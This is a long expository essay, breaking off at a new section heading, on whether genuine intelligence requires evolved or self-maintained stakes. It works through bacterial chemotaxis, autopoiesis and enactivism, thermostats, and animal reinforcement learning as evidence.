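# Evolved Preferences, Consequences and Risk, and Whether Intelligence Needs Them

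## What the argument from stakes claims

A hungry animal that eats the wrong berry may die of it. A chess program that picks the wrong move loses the game, but the loss does not harm the program, which starts the next game in the same condition. Some philosophers and scientists think this difference separates living agents from artificial systems and bears on whether artificial systems are intelligent at all. In their view, the animal has stakes, meaning that things can go well or badly for the animal itself, and not only for someone who owns or watches it. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) describes an artificial agent with needs that it must meet in order to continue, and states that language models (neural networks that learn to predict text), by contrast, "lack existential stakes".

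Step by step, the argument runs like this:

1. Natural selection produced organisms whose choices affect whether they survive.
2. That history gave organisms preferences, meaning dispositions to choose some outcomes over others consistently enough to explain what they do. It also gave them attitudes to risk, so that how variable an outcome is can matter to their choices as well as how good it is on average.
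3. Artificial systems lack this grounding.
4. Genuine intelligence requires it.
5. So artificial systems are not genuinely intelligent.

The conclusion follows from steps 3 and 4 alone. Steps 1 and 2 explain what the grounding is and give a biological reason to suspect that intelligence depends on it, but someone could accept both steps and still deny that everything intelligent must have that grounding. The argument is also valid only if "grounding" and "genuine intelligence" keep the same meaning throughout, and writers on the subject use both terms in several ways.

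### Natural selection and fitness

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals in a population differ, some of the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring tend to inherit their parents' success. Charles Darwin used the example of wolves. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they leave more young, which also have long legs. The trait spreads over many generations. Repeated enough times, this process can turn a patch of light-sensitive tissue into an eye without anyone planning it. Fitness here means an organism's expected success in surviving and leaving descendants, compared with its rivals. Its actual success also depends on chance, since even a fast, healthy wolf can drown.

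But a wolf doesn't need to want fitness as long as it chases deer. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, gives the example of squirrels, whose ancestors had to survive winter long before they had brains that could grasp what a winter is. Squirrels with an urge to hoard nuts survived more winters, so the urge spread even though the squirrels didn't understand winter. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, in a passage quoted in the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, call organisms "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". The wiki uses human taste as an example. If taste buds tracked fitness directly, people who eat too many calories and too few micronutrients might begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. They don't, because human taste is an adaptation to an older environment.

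Selection leaves animals with preferences for stand-ins for what is good for them, such as sweetness, warmth or a full store of nuts, so an animal can pursue things that aren't good for it. Animals don't choose their hunger, which weakens the common complaint that machines have their goals chosen for them by people. A narrower complaint still applies, which is that a chess program's objective concerns the position of some pieces, whereas an animal's hunger affects whether the animal survives.

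### Ancestry or upkeep

"Grounding" can mean a history of selection, in which case a system has it if it descends from a long line of ancestors that lived, died and reproduced. Daeyeol Lee, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, holds a strong version of this view. According to The Next Web's *AI must have its own goals to be truly intelligent* (2021), a review of his book *Birth of Intelligence*, Lee defines intelligence as the ability of life to solve complex problems in a variety of environments for its own self-replication. Current AI fails this test because humans choose the problems it solves. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Q&A* (2020), Lee says that people will have made truly artificial intelligence only when they have made artificial life that can physically replicate by itself. *Intelligence in humans, non-human animals, and machines* is a little more permissive. It argues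 that survival needs both shape a species' intelligence and supply the proper measure of it, and that an artificial system would need some suitable equivalent of that shaping. It concludes that nobody can currently provide one.

"Grounding" can also mean that a system maintains itself in the present, whatever its past. Jaeger (2023) uses this sense in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*. A living cell continually makes and repairs its own parts, a process biologists call autopoiesis, and from this Jaeger derives its most basic goal, which is to go on existing. An algorithm has no such goal. Its instructions, data and objectives all come from outside, so in his view it always acts on someone else's behalf. He argues that natural agency requires the drive to stay alive, and that true general intelligence requires agency. In his account, evolution is the usual source of behaviour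 that suits an organism's surroundings, but self-maintenance makes the organism an agent.

The two meanings give different results for a newly built robot that must find its own power and repair its own damage or stop working permanently. It has no ancestors, so it has no grounding on Lee's view, but it might have some on the upkeep reading. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, propose machines of roughly this kind, with a process that resembles homeostasis, the regulation by which a body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and other vital quantities within liveable limits. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) lists battery depletion and sensor damage among the conditions that could give an artificial agent stakes of its own, provided they act on its control system and do not merely appear in a text description.

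Conversely, some populations of computer programs seem to meet Lewontin's three conditions, although none of the programs does anything to keep itself running. The programs vary, copy themselves with small changes, and persist or vanish according to a score. A defender of the ancestry reading can answer that selection for a programmer's score is a poor substitute for selection by hunger and predators, and perhaps it is. But then the claim depends on the kind of selection that produced a system, which is harder to state than a simple distinction between evolved and artificial systems.

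### Performance, goals and understanding

People use "intelligence" for at least three things. One is how well a system performs across tasks such as translating, diagnosing, proving theorems or playing games, as judged by someone else. Another is achieving goals, which also involves steering towards an outcome and changing course when something blocks the way. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter use this second sense when they define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Man and Damasio object that this definition doesn't specify whose goals they are.

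The demand for stakes is most direct for the remaining sense, understanding. Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence* separates reckoning, the manipulation of representations, from judgement, which requires a system to hold its representations answerable to the world. According to the essay, machines can do a great deal of reckoning, but judgement needs "real-world threats to which the system is vulnerable", because a system with judgement has to care whether it has got things right.

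A chess program that beats every human player clearly performs intelligently, at least at chess. It also achieves a goal, though only in one very orderly environment. Its win rate does not show whether it understands chess. Much of the disagreement about stakes comes from people answering different questions about performance, goals and understanding. Jaeger, for example, accepts that algorithms can outdo humans at specific cognitive tasks but denies that they have general intelligence.

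Consciousness is a separate matter. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth takes intelligence to concern what a system can do, and consciousness to concern whether it feels like anything to be that system. He thinks that consciousness depends on being alive, yet he readily describes AI systems as having functional properties that go with intelligence. Stakes are also distinct from feelings. Something can be bad for an organism that feels nothing, though the two are easy to confuse because a threat to the body usually hurts in humans. Similarly, some creatures feel valence, the positive or negative value that a state has for a system, but feeling is not part of its definition. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes an agent that has "something at stake" and also experiences its own condition as better or worse. An experiment that showed a benefit from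 the agent's needs would not show that the experience had contributed anything.

### How much turns on the definition

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, define intelligence as having four properties: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience. They use "grounding" to mean the link between symbols and things outside the symbols, such as the link between the word "berry" and berries. The term does not refer to ancestry or upkeep.

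Ma and Narayanan say that a purely predictive system models which symbols tend to follow which but does not rank any of them as better or worse. Motivation supplies a ranking and a push towards the higher-ranked states. It does not have to come from the system's own needs, so including it does not concede the argument from stakes. Ma and Narayanan write that an "uncaring computer algorithm" that only follows instructions could be intelligent if it achieves its goals effectively, and they describe survival as "just a difficult and long-spanning goal" in a changing world. On their account, organisms needed intelligence because surviving was hard, and a sufficiently complex goal in a sufficiently complex digital environment could require it too.

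Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model with tools and a memory that has to earn a certain amount of money online within a fixed time. A cooperative human sets the goal and carries out the agent's requests, such as getting past a website's check for bots, but the agent has to supply all the ideas. It might sell code fixes or small software tools, compare what each brings in, and shift its effort accordingly. In a footnote, they assume that computation and energy cost the agent essentially nothing. That is a reasonable simplification for a paper about bodies, but it removes what a defender of stakes would want to keep. An agent that had to pay for its own electricity out of its earnings, and shut down when it couldn't, would be much closer to the hungry animal. We can't tell from the example whether it would also be better at earning money.

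Jaeger's definition, by contrast, has seven items: reasoning, problem solving, learning, common sense, autonomously setting and adjusting goals, coping with ambiguity, and forming new representations of what one knows. Ma and Narayanan classify the autonomous creation of goals as a feature of *human* intelligence and leave it out of their definition. A program that does every task superbly on instruction but never sets its own goals therefore fails Jaeger's definition and can pass theirs, with no difference in the evidence about the program. To that extent, Jaeger's conclusion is already in his definition. This isn't true of his whole case, since people can test a machine's common sense and how it copes with ambiguity, and his doubts about those could turn out to be wrong.

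Ma and Narayanan try to avoid choosing a definition arbitrarily by drawing on five established ones and arguing that a system with their four properties would satisfy them all. The properties don't closely match every definition. François Chollet's, for example, concerns how efficiently a learner turns experience into new skills, and a system could have all four properties and still learn very slowly. Ma and Narayanan acknowledge that interpreting their terms differently could lead to other conclusions.

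### Three meanings of "requires"

Even after the terms are defined, the claim that intelligence requires stakes has historical, functional and constitutive versions, and different evidence is relevant to each.

The historical version of the argument is that evolved stakes were the only route to intelligence. Man and Damasio suggest something close to this in a passage quoted in Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, describing high-level cognition as an outgrowth of resources that first served homeostasis. Comparisons between species can support such an account of how animals came to think, but they can't show that no other route exists. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, points out that human intelligence is the only general intelligence available for study, so it is easy to mistake what humans happen to have for what any general intelligence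 needs. An artificial system that reached intelligence by another route would count against the historical claim, but language models are an awkward test because they learn from text that evolved creatures wrote. Their success would show at most that a system can do without stakes *of its own*.

The functional version of the argument claims that a system without stakes will fail at some tasks. *From cacophony to hierarchy* argues, for example, that an agent that has to maintain itself has a motivation that does not depend on external reward, and therefore persists and adapts across novel situations. *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (2026) interprets many failures of current AI as signs that these systems lack the computations an organism needs to keep existing. The paper grants that established engineering principles can explain the most common failures one by one, and bases its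 case on the pattern they form together. This is fairly weak support, because more than one missing ingredient could explain the same pattern. A better test would give needs to one of two otherwise identical systems and compare them in situations new to both. Man and Damasio predict that their machines would function better across a range of environments, which such a comparison could confirm or refute. The prediction has to name the tasks in advance, because otherwise, whenever a system without stakes succeeds at one task, proponents can say that stakes are needed for a different one.

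According to the constitutive version, nothing without stakes counts as intelligent, however well it performs. No test score can refute this, but a clear case that it gets wrong can count against it. Lee's definition makes bacteria and trees intelligent, which he accepts. Mules are a harder case, because they almost never breed and few people would think them unintelligent for that reason. Lee could reply that the mule's brain comes from ancestors that did breed, but then the definition has to explain why ancestry should matter to what the mule can do now.

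Seth similarly notes that whether consciousness and intelligence look independent depends on whether one asks about logic, the laws of nature, or the systems that actually exist. The same distinction applies to stakes and intelligence. Before balloons, everything that got itself into the air and stayed there by its own activity was alive and had to eat. That generalisation was true of the flyers that existed, but it did not show that flying requires life or food.

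### The nine cases

Ancestry, upkeep, preferences and learning occur together in every organism that people ordinarily call intelligent, so ordinary examples cannot show which of them matters. Nine less ordinary cases help because each adds or removes one of these features.

A swimming bacterium has ancestors and must keep itself alive, but it has no brain. Rats also learn extensively from consequences, and foraging birds also choose between steady and variable supplies of food. People who cannot feel pain, or who lack normal emotional signals, have ancestors and living bodies but lack part of the inner guidance that usually comes with them. Swampman, an imaginary duplicate of a man created by pure accident, has a living body but no ancestors. Simulated creatures can have needs without a living body, and robots with needs also have physical parts that wear out or run down. AlphaZero, a program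 that taught itself chess and other board games, has a goal and learns from winning and losing, but it has no needs. Of these cases, only language models draw on an enormous written record left by creatures that had something to lose.

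## How a bacterium tells good from bad

*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, is about two thousandths of a millimetre long and has no nerves. In water where sugar is more concentrated on one side, it tends to end up on that side. Biologists call this chemotaxis, meaning movement in response to chemicals. They know the mechanism almost molecule by molecule, so we can check where, if anywhere, the cell's survival affects its behaviour.

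### Runs and tumbles

A cell swims by turning six to eight stiff, corkscrew-shaped filaments called flagella. According to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, flagella turning counterclockwise form a bundle that pushes the cell along a fairly straight path, called a run. When they turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles on the spot and ends up facing a new direction. A run lasts about 1 second on average and covers about 35 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). A tumble lasts about 0.1 seconds and turns the cell by 68 degrees on average in a thin liquid. When its surroundings aren't changing, a cell tumbles at random, so one that has just started a run is as likely to tumble in the next instant as one that has been running for three seconds.

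Lecuit's lecture slides, *Cellular Motility*, reproduce pages of the 1972 paper in which Howard Berg and Douglas Brown tracked single cells in three dimensions. One normal cell made 26 runs in about 30 seconds. A mutant that swam well but could not perform chemotaxis was tracked for about seven seconds and made one run.

The cell cannot choose a direction and can only change how soon it tumbles. It would also struggle to sense which of its two ends is nearer the food, as Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland calculated in another 1972 paper in the slides. In a gradient that falls off over 20 millimetres, the concentrations at the cell's two ends differ by 0.01 per cent. Bacteria respond to some attractants at concentrations so low that a small sampling volume at one end would hold about 60 molecules. Chance alone would typically change that count by about 8, or 13 per cent, which is far more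 than the difference between the ends.

Macnab and Koshland suspected that the cell compares concentrations over time instead. They used a rapid mixing device to move *Salmonella*, a related bacterium that swims in the same way, from one uniform concentration of attractant to another. There was no gradient left by the time they looked, so a cell that compared its two ends should have swum as usual. But the cells tumbled more than usual after a sudden drop in concentration and less after a sudden rise. Both effects gradually faded.

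This is enough to get a cell up a gradient. Suppose, to simplify, that a cell can swim only straight up or straight down the gradient at 20 micrometres per second, and that each tumble leaves it equally likely to face either way. If its upward runs last 1.5 seconds on average and its downward runs 1 second, an average pair of runs takes it 30 micrometres up and 20 down. It gains 10 micrometres in 2.7 seconds, including the time for two tumbles. Half of its runs still go down the gradient, but they end sooner. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* calls this a biased random walk. A single cell's path can look aimless even while a population clearly moves towards the food.

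### How the cell compares now with a few seconds ago

The cell detects attractants with receptors, which are membrane proteins that bind particular molecules. The receptors control an enzyme called CheA, which attaches phosphate groups to a small protein called CheY. As *Estimating cellular parameters through optimization procedures* describes, CheY that carries phosphate binds to the flagellar motors and makes them more likely to switch to clockwise rotation, which causes a tumble. Another protein, CheZ, removes the phosphate, so the signal doesn't last. When an attractant binds to a receptor, CheA becomes less active, so less CheY carries phosphate and the cell keeps running.

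With only these parts, a cell in a uniformly rich broth would hardly ever tumble, even though conditions weren't improving. Two more enzymes prevent this. CheR attaches chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, and CheB removes them. Methyl groups make CheA more active, which offsets the effect of the attractant. When the attractant rises and CheA slows down, CheB slows down too, while CheR keeps adding methyl groups until CheA returns to its usual level. Biologists call this adaptation. Adaptation is slower than binding, so the methyl groups reflect the attractant's concentration over the last few seconds, while binding reflects its current concentration. CheA's activity depends on the difference between the two.

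*Optimal chemotactic responses in stochastic environments* puts the comparison into a formula. The rate at which the cell starts to tumble equals a base rate α₀ plus a weighted sum of past concentrations. For a cell that adapts fully, we can write the weight of the concentration *s* seconds ago as

R(s) = −(a/τ)(1 − s/τ)e^(−s/τ)

where *a* is the cell's sensitivity and τ sets the length of its memory. Concentrations more recent than τ have negative weights and make a tumble less likely, whereas older ones make it more likely. The weights add up to zero, so a constant concentration has no effect, however high it is. If the concentration rises steadily by *g* per second, the sum comes to −aτg, and the tumbling rate is α₀ − aτg (or zero, if that would be negative). Swimming up the gradient makes *g* positive and lengthens the run. Swimming down makes *g* negative and shortens it.

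Real cells don't always adapt this exactly. Berg and Brown found that runs became much longer in serine, an amino acid, even with no gradient. But the formula's general prediction, that a brief pulse of attractant causes fewer tumbles at first and then more than usual, fits the behaviour of cells that researchers have fixed to a surface by one flagellum. *How the Motility Pattern of Bacteria Affects Their Dispersal and Chemotaxis* reports that such a cell responds to the pulse in two phases, beginning with a quick rise in counterclockwise rotation.

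A much longer memory would not help, because collisions with water molecules can turn a running cell by as much as 90 degrees in 10 seconds. A concentration measured 10 seconds ago may date from when the cell was swimming in a different direction. If the memory were much shorter, the cell would detect too few molecules in that time for a reliable average.

### Campbell's vicarious selectors

None of these proteins measures whether the cell is likely to survive. Donald Campbell, a founder of evolutionary epistemology (the study of knowledge as a product of evolution), called such mechanisms vicarious selectors, meaning internal tests that reject a bad action before it kills the organism. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives the example of an animal that spits out a bitter berry. The taste is "vicarious" because it substitutes for natural selection, which would otherwise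 act against eating poisonous berries only by killing the animals that ate them.

The chemoreceptor is about the simplest selector of behaviour we know. Each tumble gives the cell a new random heading, and if the attractant falls along that heading, the receptor and its enzymes cut the run short. This is trial and error, like evolution, except that an error wastes a second of swimming instead of killing the cell. Heylighen identifies the cell membrane as an even older selector, which lets useful molecules in and keeps many harmful ones out, though it selects substances rather than movements.

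In Campbell's picture, later selectors build on earlier ones. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, and an animal that can see the thorn bush and anticipate the pain needn't touch it. Any of these selectors can be wrong, as can the squirrel's urge to hoard nuts. Heylighen points out, for example, that some sweet fruit is poisonous. Selection removes lineages that make such mistakes systematically, but it doesn't prevent every mistake.

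### Why sugar is good for the cell

Calling an action good or bad assumes that some things are good for the organism and others are bad. The two main accounts of where that difference comes from correspond to the two meanings of grounding, which are ancestry and upkeep.

On the ancestry account, sugar is good for the cell because ancestors that approached it left more descendants. That history explains why the receptor exists today and determines what it is for, which philosophers call its proper function. The account allows for error, because a receptor that leads the cell into poison fails to perform that function even though every molecule in it obeys the laws of chemistry.

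On the upkeep account, sugar is good for the cell because it keeps the cell alive now. The philosopher Hans Jonas gave this idea its best-known form in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). Unlike a stone, which remains the same piece of matter, an organism lasts only by replacing its matter, so it always needs something from outside and can always fail to get it. Jonas concluded that a concern with continuing to exist is part of being alive.

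The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the term autopoiesis for self-production. In *E. coli*, chemical reactions make the membrane, and the membrane holds the ingredients of those reactions together. Both decay unless the cell keeps renewing them, a condition later writers call precariousness. Maturana and Varela originally denied that self-production gave living things any purposes, but Varela changed his mind. *Life after Kant* (2002), which he wrote with Andreas Weber, argues that an organism that produces itself thereby has purposes of its own. The philosopher Evan Thompson developed the argument in *Mind in Life* (2007). A sugar molecule is food only in relation to a cell that can metabolize it, not because of its structure alone. These writers belong to a school called enactivism, which holds that minds grow out of this kind of relation.

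Ezequiel Di Paolo, another member of the school, argued in 2005 that autopoiesis was not enough. A cell either produces itself or it doesn't. If one cell has plenty of sugar around it and another is about to run out, both are equally autopoietic, and by that definition the hungry cell is no worse off until it dies. A system could also survive disturbances just by being sturdy, without responding to how close it was to breaking down. Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity. An adaptive system registers whether it is moving towards or away from the limits within which it can survive, and changes what it is doing accordingly. An adaptive organism can therefore be better or worse off by degrees, while it still has time to act.

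Whether chemotaxis is an example of adaptivity, as it appears to be, depends on whether the cell tumbles in response to its surroundings or to its own state.

### Galactose that the cell cannot use

In 1969, Julius Adler, a biochemist at the University of Wisconsin, studied how bacteria detect food. Many biologists then thought that bacteria sensed the energy they got from a food, not the food itself. Adler filled a very thin glass tube with a solution of one chemical, pushed it into a small chamber full of *E. coli*, and waited an hour. He then spread the tube's contents on a plate and counted the colonies the next day.

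Lecuit's slides reproduce Adler's results. Mutants that lacked three enzymes for breaking down the sugar galactose, and were fed on a different sugar, still gathered strongly in tubes of galactose. Glycerol did not attract *E. coli*, even though the bacterium can grow with it as its only source of carbon and energy. Serine attracted the cells strongly, but pyruvate, which they make from serine and readily break down for energy, did not attract them at all. Other mutants had lost their attraction to a particular chemical but still digested it normally. Adler concluded that digesting a chemical is neither necessary nor sufficient for attraction to it, and that the cell detects the chemical itself, with at least five kinds of receptor.

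The ancestry account easily explains the galactose mutants. Their ancestors got food by swimming towards galactose, and the mutation removed the enzymes but left the receptor intact. Glycerol is harder to explain. Supporters of the account can suggest that a glycerol receptor would have benefited *E. coli* too little for selection to favour one. They may be right, but Adler's experiment doesn't test this, and they could say the same about any food that doesn't attract the bacterium.

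The mutants approach galactose even though it does nothing to keep them alive, which seems to count against the upkeep account. Its supporters can fairly reply that they are explaining what is good for a cell, not what it swims towards, and that the mutants are making a mistake. This reply gives a clear standard for what counts as a mistake, but it means that the cell's needs do not guide this behaviour. Di Paolo's adaptivity requires a system to respond to its own distance from breakdown, but the mechanism Adler found responds to galactose.

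In other cases, the ancestry account gives the odder answer. Some strains of *E. coli* make toxins called colicins, which a cell typically releases by bursting. The toxins kill competing bacteria, which benefits neighbouring relatives that carry the same genes, including one for immunity to the toxin. Selection favoured the trait, so on the ancestry account the bursting cell is doing what it should, but it is strange to call bursting good *for that cell*. The upkeep account comes closer to describing what the cell itself has at stake, though the ancestry account better explains why the cell has its particular receptors and habits.

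### A model that steers by metabolism

Adler's conclusion does not hold for all bacteria, or even for everything *E. coli* does. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) reviews the later evidence. The bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense* ignores chemicals that resemble its foods but that it can't digest. If researchers block its digestion of one food, it stops approaching that food but still approaches others. Igor Zhulin and collaborators even observed *E. coli* moving towards glycerol at concentrations similar to those Adler used. *E. coli* also moves towards oxygen only if it is using the oxygen.

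Egbert and colleagues simulated a cell with no receptors to see how much it could do. The cell takes in two resources, one for energy and one for material, and turns them into a catalyst that speeds up its own production. The catalyst steadily decays, so the cell needs a continuing supply of both resources. The only link between this chemistry and the cell's behaviour is that more catalyst makes the cell more likely to tumble. A poorly fed cell therefore wanders widely, while a well-fed one tumbles so often that it stays roughly in place. Adler's *E. coli* behaves differently, running for longer when conditions improve.

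In the first of six experiments, 100 simulated cells started evenly spread over a square area and gathered where the two resources were most concentrated. When the researchers also spread a second kind of food everywhere, the cells stayed put instead of gathering there. In another experiment, the cells settled around two separate foods. Halfway through, the researchers added a chemical that made one food indigestible, and the cells left that food but remained attracted to the other. A poison that blocked metabolism drove cells away, although they had no sensor for it.

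The cell's past could also change what attracted it. In one experiment, cells could use a food on the right only if they had already picked up another substance from a strip on the left. Only cells that had wandered through the strip later gathered at the food. In the last experiment, the two resources increased in different directions, and there was also a patch of poison. The cells gathered where the combination of all three allowed their metabolism to run well, rather than where either resource was highest.

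These results bear on the functional version of the argument from stakes, the claim that a system without stakes will fail at some tasks. A cell that steers by its metabolism can react to anything that affects its metabolism, including a poison that neither it nor its ancestors have met. A galactose receptor would not help with such a poison. Egbert and colleagues also imagine two chemicals that are each poisonous alone but nourishing together. Their cell would respond correctly to both cases without any new parts, while a cell that relied on receptors would need special machinery.

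The model has limitations, several of which the paper states. Egbert and colleagues chose the energies that set the reaction rates by hand, so that the cells would show the behaviour of interest. The model cells use no energy to swim and never use up the food around them. The paper presents the model as a proof of concept, not a description of how any real bacterium works.

Egbert and colleagues also say that the catalyst doesn't strictly need to speed up its own production for chemotaxis to work. A simpler reaction would have given much of the same behaviour. So most of the benefit seems to come from linking movement to an internal measure of how well the system is doing, and a system could have such a measure without producing itself or being at risk. The direction of this link also matters. If the catalyst had made cells run instead of tumble, well-fed cells would have swum away from their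 food. The researchers set the direction in the simulation, while natural selection is the obvious explanation for why it is right in real bacteria.

Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, compared basic forms of the two kinds of steering in another model and found that each fails to prolong the cell's survival in some situations. A simple switch between them combined them effectively, and there is experimental evidence that *E. coli* has both. Having both would be useful because a cell that relies only on its metabolism can't respond to a poison until the poison has begun to work, while one that relies only on its receptors can swim towards food it can't digest.

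### What has to exist before evolution can start

Selection may explain why a bacterium's mechanisms suit its needs, but it can only act on something that already exists. Hamidi and Deacon (2025) develop this point in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* by asking where an agent's reward comes from. In reinforcement learning, reward is the numerical score that a program learns to increase. If an engineer wrote the rule for the score, the agent's goals come from the engineer. In an animal, we can say that reward comes from keeping quantities such as blood sugar near certain levels. Those levels need an explanation too, and the usual one is evolution. But Hamidi and Deacon argue that evolution presupposes things that persist and reproduce, so it can't be the final source of agency.

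Hamidi and Deacon ultimately base their explanation on thermodynamics, the physics of energy and disorder. An organism is highly ordered, and it falls apart unless something keeps rebuilding it. They argue that an agent has to use energy in a way that preserves the conditions for its own existence. A candle flame is also an ordered flow of energy, but it burns through the wax it depends on. Their minimal example of an agent, the autogen, combines two chemical processes. In one, catalysts produce each other. In the other, molecules assemble themselves into a container. The catalysts make the material for the container, and the container keeps the catalysts together. Either process alone would exhaust itself, but together they can repair damage and reproduce. In their view, genes came later and stored an organisation that already existed.

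The best reply from the ancestry side is that something did have to persist before evolution could begin, but that this doesn't make persistence the source of an organism's goals. Evolution also requires chemical bonds, and nobody thinks that goals come from them. Self-maintenance supplies at most one very general goal, to keep going. It doesn't explain why *E. coli* approaches serine and not pyruvate, or why some cells burst to poison their competitors. Viruses also evolve, even though a virus outside a cell does nothing to maintain itself. Hamidi and Deacon could correctly answer that viruses depend on cells that do maintain themselves, but this would still mean that the thing that evolves needn't be the thing that maintains itself.

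Hamidi and Deacon have a good case against the view that selection explains agency from the very beginning. They claim less for their positive argument. They call minimal agency of this kind necessary but not sufficient for a theory of human agency, and they say they haven't shown how such a process could start evolution within a brain. Their proposed unit also persists through reproduction, so it already contains part of what the ancestry account requires.

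### Thermostats

A thermostat measures a room's temperature and turns on the heating when the room is too cold. In the bacterium, the enzymes that return CheA to its usual activity correct deviations in much the same way. If correcting deviations is enough to make sugar good for a bacterium, it should also make warmth good for a thermostat, which hardly anyone believes.

One could accept that the thermostat has a goal but insist that it is a very small one. In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) treat the level that a self-regulating system maintains as the most basic kind of goal, even if the system doesn't know it has one. They rank agents partly by how far their goals extend in space and time. A bacterium tracks the sugar around it, whereas a person can work towards stable food prices over the next century. A thermostat would presumably rank near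 the bottom. So a system can have a goal without having stakes, which is plausible, but this leaves open what the bacterium has besides a goal.

Supporters of the ancestry account can say that a person chose the thermostat's setting, while natural selection shaped the bacterium's receptors. But an engineer could breed thermostat designs in a computer, keeping the best performers in each generation, and warmth still wouldn't be good for the winning thermostat. To exclude this case, supporters would have to count only selection through the system's own survival and reproduction, which would make their account depend on upkeep again.

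The upkeep account is more direct: food is good for the bacterium because the bacterium needs it to maintain itself. Jonas, criticising the early theorists of feedback machines, distinguished serving a purpose from having one. If someone rewires a thermostat so that it heats a hot room, the people in the room suffer but the thermostat keeps working. If a mutation made the bacterium swim away from food, the bacterium would be more likely to starve, and if it did, its steering mechanism would decay with the rest of it.

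A thermostat in a mountain hut, with a battery that fails in a hard frost, would get around this answer, because it keeps itself running by keeping the hut warm. Enactivists can reply that it doesn't make its own parts, and that it stays intact when it stops and will work again with a new battery. But laboratories routinely freeze *E. coli*, which stops its metabolism, and revive it years later. The clearest remaining difference is that the bacterium makes its own parts. Later sections describe robots with needs of their own, which raise the question of how much of this self-production is necessary.

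The thermostat in the hut depends on the temperature it maintains, which gives it something like a stake in the result, but it controls the temperature no better than an identical one with a reliable power supply. The receptors of *E. coli* likewise work whether or not the bacterium benefits. They led Adler's mutants to galactose even though the mutants could not use it as food.

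## How rats turn consequences into preferences

A rat can learn that something is useless to it, which Adler's mutant bacteria could not do with galactose. If pressing a lever has always brought food and the food stops coming, the rat eventually stops pressing. No ancestor of a laboratory rat ever met a lever, so a rat's attraction to one has to come from its own experience of what happened after pressing it.

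### The law of effect

In the 1890s, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in wooden boxes with food outside. A cat could open the door by, for example, pulling a loop of wire. At first it clawed and bit at everything until it happened to pull the loop. Over many trials it gradually stopped making the useless movements, and its escape time fell, unevenly, from minutes to seconds. Thorndike called the principle behind this the law of effect. In a given situation, an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response if satisfaction closely follows it, and less likely if discomfort follows, even if the animal doesn't understand how the response works.

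The law would be circular if "satisfaction" just meant whatever makes an animal repeat a response. Psychologists can avoid this by checking whether a consequence that strengthens one response also strengthens others. Food does, since a hungry animal will learn many different responses to get it.

In *Selection by Consequences*, B. F. Skinner (1981) argued that this kind of learning is a second form of natural selection. An animal's behaviour varies, and the variants that bring food become more common. Skinner called a consequence that strengthens behaviour in this way a reinforcer. In both processes, past consequences explain what looks like purpose. A species has eyes because ancestors that saw better left more offspring, and a rat presses a lever because earlier presses brought food, not because of the food still to come.

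Skinner also listed differences between reinforcement and natural selection. Reinforcement is fast enough to watch, and an experimenter can build up a complicated action by rewarding closer and closer approximations to it. A reinforced action stays in one animal's repertoire rather than passing from parent to offspring as genes do.

A more serious difference between natural selection and reinforcement is what counts as success. A gene spreads because its carriers leave more descendants, and no separate mechanism has to evaluate the gene. A lever press becomes more common only because the rat's brain already treats food as a reinforcer, which leaves the question of why food has this effect and sawdust doesn't. Skinner argued that natural selection produced both the susceptibility to particular reinforcers and the ability to learn from them. A reinforcer is in effect one of Campbell's vicarious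 selectors, but it also changes what the animal does next time.

Skinner thought that selection by consequences occurs only in living things and in machines that living things make. He allowed that a computer could model reinforcement if a living thing had programmed it. This condition concerns the machine's origin, and gives no reason to think that the machine would learn less well from a reinforcer its programmer chose than a rat does from one it inherited.

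### Taste with nausea, noise with shock

The law of effect does not specify which cues an animal will connect with which consequences. Many psychologists once assumed that animals could learn almost any pairing. Garcia and Koelling (1966) tested this assumption in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*. They gave rats water with a distinctive taste, and each lick set off a flash of light and a click. They then made some rats ill with X-rays or a toxin and gave others electric shocks. Afterwards, they offered the rats water with only the taste and water with only the light and click.

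Garcia (1981) describes the results and recalls that several journals rejected the paper. Rats that had been ill avoided sweet water but went on drinking bright, noisy water. Shocked rats did the reverse. Both groups had met the taste, the light and the noise together, so each had the chance to learn either connection. Garcia's team repeated the experiment with hungry rats and food pellets, with pellet size replacing light and noise. After illness, the rats avoided the taste but not the size, and after shock they avoided the size but not the taste.

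*The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* discusses how the original experiment lacked important controls, which later research supplied. For instance, illness might make a rat wary of all tastes, and shock might make it jumpy about all noises, without the rat having learned any association.

Selection is the likely explanation for the bias. In the wild, food is a common cause of nausea and taste helps to identify food, while sudden pain in the skin usually comes from something the animal can see, hear or touch. A rat that linked nausea just as readily to every sight and sound of the past few hours would need many more poisonings to learn the cause. Rats are unlikely to pick up the bias from experience, because Gemberling and Domjan found it in 1982 in one-day-old pups, which had not eaten the thousands of meals an adult has. The pups connected illness with a taste, and shock with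 the texture of the floor. So selection supplies both a list of reinforcers and something like a guess about what causes what, before the animal has any evidence of its own.

### A lever that predicts horrible salt

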